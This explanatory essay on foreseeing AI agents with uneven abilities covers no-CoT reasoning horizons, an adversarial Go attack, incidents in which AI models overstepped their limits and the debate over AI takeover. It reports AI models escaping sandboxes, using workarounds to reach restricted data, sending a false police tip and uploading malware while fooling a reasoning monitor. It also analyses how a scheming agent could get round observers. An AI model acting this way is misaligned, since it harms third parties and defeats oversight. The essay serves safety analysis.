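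The protection depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured this by making GPT-6 Astra answer directly and comparing its success with the time the problems take people. Its 50% horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, is estimated at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics problems. The horizon for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was about three minutes.

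Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers predicted that unwritten horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra was probably already at that level in 2026.

The estimate is rough because the test had too few long problems. GPT-6 Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of problems, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets, with problems lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed it would fail them all. That assumption lowered the main estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. If GPT-6 Astra could solve some problems of that length without writing, the true horizon would be longer.

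Its abilities without written reasoning are also very uneven. It solved 55% of ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles this way, where GPT-5.5 had solved 1%, but its sudoku score rose only from 25% to 31%. No existing problem set directly measures strategic planning without written reasoning, so its ability there could be well above or below the average.

In half an hour of thought, a person can invent a cover story or choose which of two files to alter, but can rarely plan a long campaign against people who are trying to prevent it. To plan such a campaign, a model would probably have to write something down or reason in many short stretches. Each stretch could be invisible, and the model wouldn't need to leave itself a note if it reached the same conclusion every time it looked at the situation.

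Text that looks meaningless can help as well. When the researchers added a string of 500 counting numbers to competition mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%. The numbers contained no readable reasoning, but they gave the network more room to compute. An observer who reads every word can therefore still miss some of the thinking. An observer with access to the model could also see what it chooses in similar situations without written reasoning, which would reveal some of the steps it can find without writing them out.

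## Surprises caused by weakness and unfamiliar methods

An agent can be worse than people overall and still surprise them by searching options that people handle badly. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description.

Some of these surprises happen because an agent can earn a good score without doing the task its designer had in mind. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was taking a test of its hacking skills inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. Willison (2026) recounts that it broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to get the answers. That took considerable skill, but a much weaker program has exploited its task in a similar way.

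### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a new program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network but had no access to its weights.

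The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. Play stops when both sides pass, and under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, stray enemy stones can stop an area from counting as territory. The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered through an area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points. Human amateurs could beat this adversary, but it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

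Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second adversary against the patched program. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of a game, KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99%, and it often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. The second adversary also beat the unpatched KataGo:

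| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. At 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Searching further helped KataGo, but it still lost most games to a program that human amateurs could beat.

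One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the method from records of the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other top programs. People could understand and carry out the plan, but they hadn't thought of it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals practised with it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

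KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The adversary's results got steadily worse, and it lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 simulations a move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. Wang and colleagues think that much more defensive training of this kind might make the attack take too much computing to find.

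Before the attack, anyone who knew KataGo's record would have confidently predicted that it would beat an amateur-level opponent. Vingean uncertainty applies only to the moves, but here the prediction about winning was wrong too. KataGo's record came from games against opponents who were trying to play Go well, so it was weak evidence of how KataGo would do against an opponent trained entirely to find its mistakes. Such a weakness can have little effect in ordinary games but decide every game against an opponent who knows about it.

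### What people infer from one answer

A human player as strong as KataGo would notice that a huge group of stones was about to die, so it is natural to assume that KataGo would too. People make similar assumptions about language models, which Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

In the online survey, respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects such as mathematics, literature and law.

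In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers didn't change people's estimates. For example, seeing a model answer a physics question might tell someone nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used more of these in later rounds. They collected 18,972 examples in all. People's inferences seem to follow a pattern, since BERT could predict which answers would change their estimates. It did this better than larger and newer models.

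Vafa and colleagues then compared that pattern with what real models could do. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes were minor, but did worse when mistakes were serious, because people became overconfident about them after a short interaction. In those cases, more capable models such as GPT-4 could perform worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

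An example from the paper shows how a better model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus. Someone who correctly judges what the first model can do will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they give it equal numbers of problems in each, it will get a third of them wrong.

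The survey measured judgements about a single exchange with an unnamed model. People who have used one model for months may know its habits much better, and users in 2026 have seen many more odd failures than respondents had in 2024. But an observer facing a new agent is in much the same position as the respondents. Generalizing from one task to another can also make observers underestimate an agent, if a mistake in counting coffee mugs convinces them that it couldn't find a flaw in their network.

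### Gaps that users can't see

People would soon correct these judgements through experience if a model's failures were easy to locate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) examines what happens when users know a system's average reliability but not its reliability on the task in front of them.

Gans, an economist, compares the system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks whose answers it knows. For tasks between two pylons, it has to estimate from the known answers on either side, and its estimates are worst in the middle of the span. If the pylons stand at a and b, the expected squared error at point x is

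σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

This is zero at each pylon and a quarter of the span's length at the midpoint. The average over the span is a sixth of its length.

Suppose a bridge's spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. An engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But somebody walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span length, weighted by distance walked, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker can accept an average of up to 6 metres, the engineer's figure makes the bridge look safe when it isn't. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A test of an AI system can mislead in the same way if it takes too many questions from subjects the system covers well.

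In the full model, pylons stand at random places, with λ of them per unit of distance on average. The average span is 1/λ long, but a randomly chosen task falls in a span that averages 2/λ. The average error is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ). If q is the largest average error at which the system is still worth using, a user who can't see the pylons should rely on it only when

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

A user who could see where the pylons are would do better by using the system near them and avoiding the middle of long spans. When q is 1/(3λ), using the system blindly is worth nothing on average, but using it only where it is reliable enough is worth about a third as much as using a system that is always right. Gans adds that users can learn from experience where the system is reliable, but slowly when tasks differ in many ways.

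Doubling the number of pylons in the simple bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Errors get smaller, but 80% of the walker's distance is still on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while average scores improve. The result depends on new pylons following the same pattern as the old ones. A company that found the longest spans and added pylons there would make the bridge more even, which is roughly what KataGo's developers tried to do with ring positions.

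The model also assumes that nobody chooses users' tasks to cause trouble. An opponent who finds the longest span can attack at its midpoint every time, as Wang and colleagues' adversary did. So the average error, which matters to an ordinary user, can be far lower than the error someone facing an opponent should expect.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Agents that act in the world can surprise observers by what they choose to do as well as by what they get wrong. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude models had taken during tests and internal use:

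- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the server belonged to a university and one of the databases belonged to a state agency that charged for access. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal. It described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given.

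On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then performing them, and one of the pages concerned the murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

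According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police told reporters that they learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them in October. They then found it in the website's records, where it was marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to them.

Sending the tip took no skill beyond filling in a form, and almost anyone would know not to invent a sighting in a murder case. The people who wrote the instructions may have left out forms because they didn't imagine that Claude would use one this way. By contrast, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face used an impressive method, but its purpose was foolish, because a test of hacking skill is worthless if the candidate has the answers. The actions on the university server and with the shortened links fall somewhere in between. Claude had to find workarounds, but a competent programmer could have found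 them too and would usually have known to ask first.

It is hard to say how often Claude does such things because, as Rijo notes, Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs of a hacking exercise, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. If each run had the same chance of going wrong, an observer who watched five of them would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

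### How the two kinds of surprise differ

When a surprise comes from skill, an observer who knows how skilled the agent is can still predict the outcome. Someone who trusted AlphaGo could expect move 37 to help it win without knowing why. A surprise from weakness makes the outcome uncertain as well as the action. The false tip was marked as spam, but it could have led detectives to question innocent people, and an observer could not have predicted which would happen from the agent's abilities.

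Weak play is also harder to predict in detail, because bad moves usually outnumber good ones. If a chess position has three good moves and 30 bad ones, knowing that a player is strong narrows the likely moves to about three, while knowing that the player is weak rules out very little.

But some weaknesses follow a pattern that an observer can learn to expect. Anyone who has studied the ring attack can predict both KataGo's mistake and the result of the game. A weakness like this surprises people mainly the first time, whereas an agent with better ideas may keep surprising them with new ideas.

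Whether a move is skilful can also depend on the opponent. The adversary's strange moves won almost every game against KataGo but lost to amateurs. An observer who had seen only the losses would have concluded that the adversary played badly, which was true against every opponent except programs that shared KataGo's flaw.

The false tip also differs from the other cases because there was no plan behind it to foresee. Claude was performing an example task it had just made up. An observer who searched for a hidden purpose would have made the mistake that Campbell attributed to Kasparov's team.

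### What a single act reveals

Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be expert or clumsy in some field. Experts make a strange-looking move 2% of the time, and 90% of these moves work. Clumsy agents make one 5% of the time, and 20% of these work. The observer's estimate then changes as follows:

| What the observer has seen | Chance that the agent is an expert |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
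| One strange move, result unknown | 29% |
| One strange move that worked | 64% |
| Three strange moves that all worked | 85% |

The order of events matters more than the invented percentages. When the agent makes the strange move, which is when a response would be most useful, clumsiness is the better guess. The evidence of skill comes only with the results, and in a long plan those may come too late. An uneven agent makes this worse because it can be expert in one field and clumsy in the next, so the observer may have to start again at 50% in each field.

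Even a full record of an act and its results may not show why the agent did it. During another hacking exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. It couldn't pay for a phone number to register an email address, so it had found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

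The prompt had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation for the attack and for similar incidents involving two other models, and described them as closer to operational failures.

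In September, Anthropic withdrew that account. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it could see. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. A simple mistake by the model about its surroundings would not explain these results. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless.

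The same tests gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Opus 4.7 had realised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Both models had broken into real companies' systems during the same kind of exercise, but a clearer statement of what was allowed would probably have helped only with Opus 4.7.

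Good behaviour can mislead observers too. The third model, an internal research system, stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. But it continued in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from earlier points in the episode, so an observer who saw only the original run might have wrongly trusted it to stop.

These experiments require the model and a complete record of what it saw. Most outside observers have neither, and reading the agent's reasoning is an imperfect substitute. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads reasoning to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation convinced the monitor as well.

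An observer who can't tell skill from poor judgement can still limit what the agent can reach. After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. A model without a connection can't send a false tip or upload a malicious package, whatever its reasons. The Hugging Face break-in shows the limit of this approach, since that model was supposed to be in a sandbox but was skilled enough to get out.

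## Whether an agent with uneven abilities can carry out an unforeseen plan

An agent with uneven abilities could think of a plan that no observer would have thought of, then fail at a part that most people would find easy. How much protection this weakness gives depends on whether the agent can work around it and whether anyone notices when the agent fails.

### A plan as a chain of steps

Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the result of one step doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is then

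P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀,

where each p is the agent's chance of completing one step.

| Agent | Average chance per step | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at 99%, one at 20% | 91.1% | 18% |
| Ten steps at 85% | 85% | 20% |
| Ten steps at 91.1% | 91.1% | 39% |
| Nine steps at 99%, one at 90% | 98.1% | 82% |

The uneven agent in the first row has a higher average than the even agent in the second, but is slightly less likely to complete the plan. If it were equally able at all ten steps, with the same average, its chances would more than double.

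Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise the uneven agent's chances only from 18% to 20%, while raising the weak step to 90% would bring them to 82%. An observer who follows the average success rate across steps would see it rise from 91% to 98% and could easily miss that the plan had become likely to succeed. The jaggedness index would fall as the weak step improved, but it wouldn't show whether weakness at that step had been keeping any dangerous plan from being likely to succeed.

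### Retries, helpers and other routes

The multiplication allows one try at each step. Suppose instead that the agent can repeat the weak step until it succeeds or until somebody notices a failure and stops it. If each try succeeds with probability p, and observers notice a failed try with probability d, the step eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 20% and the other nine steps still at 99%, the results are:

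| Chance that observers notice a failed try | Weak step eventually succeeds | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 18% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 5% | 83% | 76% |

Most of the protection in this example comes from observers noticing the agent's failures. If they miss 19 failures out of 20, the weak ability does little more than delay the plan.

Retries help less when an agent's attempts at a step tend to all succeed or all fail, as Nguyen and Fithian found with software tasks.

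The agent could also pay or trick a person into doing the step. Suppose the helper succeeds 95% of the time but has a one in four chance of alerting someone who stops the plan. The step then works about 71% of the time and the whole plan 65%, far better than the agent would manage alone.

An agent can also avoid a step it can't carry out. In its attack on PyPI, Claude Mythos 5 couldn't pay for a phone number, so it found a free email provider. An observer who had estimated its chance of buying a phone number would have been assessing a plan it didn't use.

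A similar dispute arose over the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which a fictional AI called Sable takes over the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the story strings together improbable events, in which the AI makes biological weapons and blackmails whoever is in its way, everyone gives in, and the authorities notice nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that a single failure would not save everybody, because Sable tries several approaches, keeps backups and expects many of its moves to fail. He added that the story could still work if some people became suspicious.

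Mowshowitz is right that multiplying the probabilities of the events in one story gives the chance of that story, which is always low, and not the chance of a takeover by any route. But a backup route helps only if it can succeed where the first one failed. Two independent routes with a 20% chance each give a combined chance of 36%. If both depend on the same ability, which the agent may lack, and so succeed or fail together, the combined chance stays at 20%.

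### Unevenness as protection

Morris and colleagues think a very uneven AI system arguably poses a lower risk of escaping human control than a more even one. It may be a specialist without the breadth to carry out a complex plan across several fields on its own. It would still need people to fill its gaps, and those people would see some of what it was doing. They add that planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and knowledge of the field, so a rise in a model's weakest abilities could be a warning sign.

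The paper warns that a model with superhuman skill in one field and little common sense could still cause accidents by pursuing a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, which it calls the "Golem Problem". It also calls for research on how measures of jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's abilities, relate to real risks. The idea that unevenness keeps an agent from carrying out an unforeseen plan is therefore still a hypothesis.

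In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive at different times in different fields, so neither the United States nor China would gain an absolute advantage all at once. He thinks even real gains from AI will often take years to change the balance of power, because someone must first validate the discovery or manufacture the product.

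A lone agent would face the same delays if it needed factories or laboratories. But Mazarr's argument is about overall dominance. He expects separate dangers along the way, including AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and models that cause harm without anyone directing them to. Shutting down a hospital's computers takes far fewer abilities than ruling a country, so uneven abilities are weaker protection against smaller plans.

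### Unevenness as a hidden danger

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one or two extreme strengths may be enough to defeat people, an uneven AI could become dangerous earlier than an even one with the same average ability.

Suppose one AI scores 6 on each of five abilities, while another scores 10 in hacking and 5 in the other four, so both average 6. The uneven AI can carry out a plan that needs only a 10 in hacking, which the even one can't, but it would fail at a plan that needs at least a 6 in everything, which the even one could carry out. Whether unevenness is reassuring therefore depends on what the dangerous plans require, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

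Low scores can also falsely reassure observers. Someone who believes that a takeover requires skill with robots may worry less after seeing that a model can't fold a towel, even though the model could carry out a plan entirely on computers. Observers can also overestimate a model. It might fail at plans that its scores suggest it could manage because it lacks an ability nobody thought to test, such as noticing when a supplier is lying.

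Morris and colleagues give the example of an unexpected jump in a model's ability to find software flaws, which could put power grids or banks at risk before defenders caught up. AISI's network test in December makes this easier to imagine, although the network had no active defenders. Morris and colleagues also think a model probably needs some minimum of memory or planning ability to have any large effect, however good it is at mathematics. Their view falls between the two positions, since they expect extreme strengths to matter only above that minimum.

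A weakness that protects people this year may be gone next year. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) criticises forecasts in which AI keeps improving at what it already does well but gains no new skills. AI first wrote working code in 2021, but only in short snippets that a person had to check. It has written code on its own only since 2025. The essay doesn't predict which skills AI will gain or in what order, and past gains don't guarantee that every gap will close. But anyone whose safety plan depends on a particular gap needs a reason to expect that gap to last.

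### Gradual progress and sudden success

If a missing ability improves slowly, it seems observers should have time to see the danger coming. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Rob Bensinger disagreed, among other points, about whether observers would see it. Bensinger works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In a review that Bensinger quotes in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill said that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He argued that people could use this period to put large numbers of AI systems to work on making the next generation safe, and could learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems would be like. They would first try to align or control a system somewhat below human level, then use its help with a slightly better one,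 and so on. MacAskill thought it misguided to say that a gradual rise in AI ability would have little or no value.

Bensinger read the review as a call to let companies race ahead. MacAskill replied that this misrepresented him and that the option to slow AI development would be extremely valuable. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and his own published range is 1% to 10%. He wants people to pursue many technical and political measures that would each help a little.

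MacAskill expects progress to be gradual but also fast. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at the current rate would happen in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger acceleration at 10% to 20%.

Bensinger's main answer is that smooth progress in ability needn't produce smooth progress in practical power. In his analogy, a general who receives one new soldier a day eventually has enough for a coup, even though someone might argue that such slow growth rules one out. Tests on the general while he is too weak to stage a coup may not show what he will do once he can.

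The chain of steps gives the same result without any sudden jump in ability. Suppose an agent's failure rate on every step of a ten-step plan halves each year:

| Year | Failure rate per step | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% |

At a constant rate of improvement, the plan's chance of success rises from very low to above 50% in three years. If progress sped up as MacAskill expects, the same rise would take between seven months and a year.

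This doesn't refute MacAskill, because in the table, agents that try the plan in year 1 fail about nine times out of ten, and those failures give observers a warning they can learn from. In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for Asterisk, Clara Collier likewise argues that gradual progress would give people several distinct chances to get things right. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says she would agree that the risk of everyone dying is unacceptably high. She objects to the book's claim that nothing anyone now plans to do can work.

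The warnings stop if the agent waits until it is likely to win. A general can decide when to attack by counting his soldiers, but an AI would have to judge its own abilities, and an uneven one might misjudge them. If it overestimated itself, it would act too early and probably fail, perhaps in public. Claude Mythos 5's attack on PyPI was reckless rather than patient, and it left Anthropic with a record to study. Later models may judge their chances better.

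Observers of AI are like people who don't know how large an army a coup takes. Bensinger points out that trends in AI ability are little help in predicting at what point a particular practical ability will appear. MacAskill's hope therefore depends on earlier systems revealing enough and on people using the time well. Mowshowitz agrees that a period with AI at around the level of gifted humans is a major source of hope, but expects it to last years rather than decades.

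### Which abilities an agent could do without

The two sides disagree partly about which abilities a dangerous plan needs. People who see unevenness as protection have to assume that every such plan depends on something the agent does badly and can't replace. Their opponents have to assume that the agent can find at least one plan that uses only its strengths and easily replaced abilities.

The second assumption looks easier to satisfy in a rich domain. If one workable plan in ten avoids the weak ability, an agent that considers 50 unrelated plans has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one such plan. But the plans may be related. If the only copy of a document is on paper in a locked room, every plan to steal it requires someone to enter the room.

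Four abilities come up repeatedly in these arguments:

| Ability | What could replace it | When a replacement is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range planning | Short steps with quick feedback, or a plan from a person | Early choices are costly and can't be undone |
| Persuasion | Money, stolen passwords, or messages to a great many people | One particular person must agree |
| Secrecy | Speed, or an observer who is slow to act | The plan takes months and someone could stop it |
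| Knowledge of the observer | Harmless tests of what triggers a response | A single alarm would end the plan |

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a plan that depends on deception could still work. If one person in 500 falls for an ordinary fraudulent message, an agent that sends it to 5,000 people can expect about ten victims. The agent would need exceptional persuasive skill only if its plan depended on deceiving one cautious person.

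Working around one weak ability can make an agent rely more on another. Every person the agent hires might reveal the plan. If each of ten helpers has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten keep quiet is only about 60%. Sending thousands of messages also gives thousands of people something to report. An agent that is bad at several things may therefore run out of ways to compensate, because each one makes secrecy harder.

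Testing the observer has a similar drawback. A smuggler could post a few legal parcels in strange wrapping to see which ones customs officers open. This would teach the smuggler something about the inspections without requiring any insight into how the officers think, but the wrapping might make an alert officer suspicious.

In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fictional AI Sable has a long-term memory of what it learns. AI in Context left this memory out of its retelling for simplicity, as its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains. The Sable in the retelling is closer to a scaled-up language model, reasons in text and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context concludes that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario. A writer can tell a similar story without long-term memory, but that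 doesn't show that a real agent would manage without it, because the writer decides which steps succeed.

### AI forecasters and professional forecasters

Observers can use AI too, and forecasting contests may show how much it would help. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people with bots, meaning language models that developers have set up to research and answer questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the questions cover fields such as science, health, geopolitics and AI. Professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus answer some of them each season.

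In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

Bots also rose quickly in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and a newer one came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. A bot from the start-up Preseen came third that spring, according to Astral Codex Ten. In July, Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. AI systems took the top two places in September, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

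ForecastBench, a separate test, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they saw alongside the question, and none demonstrably beat it, so a forecaster could have done well by copying the price.

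Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think people are already close to the limit because so much of what happens is random. A gap that shrinks from 20 points to almost nothing and stays there for a second season fits their view. The same pattern would also appear if bots were about to pull ahead, so two seasons are too few to tell which explanation is right.

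If such a limit exists, it would also constrain a scheming agent. A plan that depended on who won next year's election would be a gamble for both the agent and the observer, however clever they were.

### From forecasting events to foreseeing an opponent

Some forecasting skills should carry over to foreseeing an agent's plans. An observer needs to gather scattered evidence, judge how often similar things happen and revise the estimate when something changes. AI can do this cheaply. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked a bot from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The bot took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's bot gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. An observer could ask such a bot about hundreds of suspected plans, more than any team of professionals would have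 time to study.

But someone has to think of a plan before anyone can judge how likely it is. A contest question such as "Will the US attack Iran?" already names the event, so a Metaculus score doesn't measure the ability to think of unknown plans. A bot might be good at that too, but observers would need a different test to find out.

A hidden plan also has no market price for forecasters to copy and few news reports for them to read. It may be unlike anything in the records they use to estimate how often things happen. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is less evidence about how bots handle long-term or truly strange events. When Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's bot gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's 2.2%. He doubted that the bots were good at such questions, but admitted that he had an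 interest in the treaty succeeding.

The largest difference is that an opponent can react to the forecast and, unlike a voter who reads an election forecast, has a reason to make it wrong. Suppose an agent has three equally good plans and the observer can guard against only one. The observer's AI gives them chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the observer guards against the most likely one. An agent that can run the same AI will predict this and choose one of the other two. The observer would do better to choose at random which plan to guard against, which stops the agent one time in three whatever the agent knows.

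Prediction markets provide some evidence of how an AI performs against rivals. A start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, where people bet on events. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest. Much of the profit probably came from speed and diligence, since the AI could search hundreds of markets for mispriced bets. The other bettors were trying to make money, but most weren't hiding a plan from the AI.

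A more direct test would give one AI a secret objective in a simulated company and ask observers, with and without an AI assistant, to list its possible next moves and assign each a probability. Scoring the lists separately from the probabilities would show whether the assistant helped observers think of plans or only judge them. In some runs, the AI with the secret objective should also be able to see the assistant, since help that stops working under those conditions would be of little use against a capable opponent.

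In the meantime, observers could use AI to watch for the steps an uneven agent does badly. They may not understand how it intends to break into a laboratory's computers, but if it can't handle physical materials, it will need a person to receive a delivery. An AI that reads every order and payment could flag the delivery without working out the rest of the plan. This works only if the observers know the agent's current weaknesses and the agent has no way to avoid the delivery.
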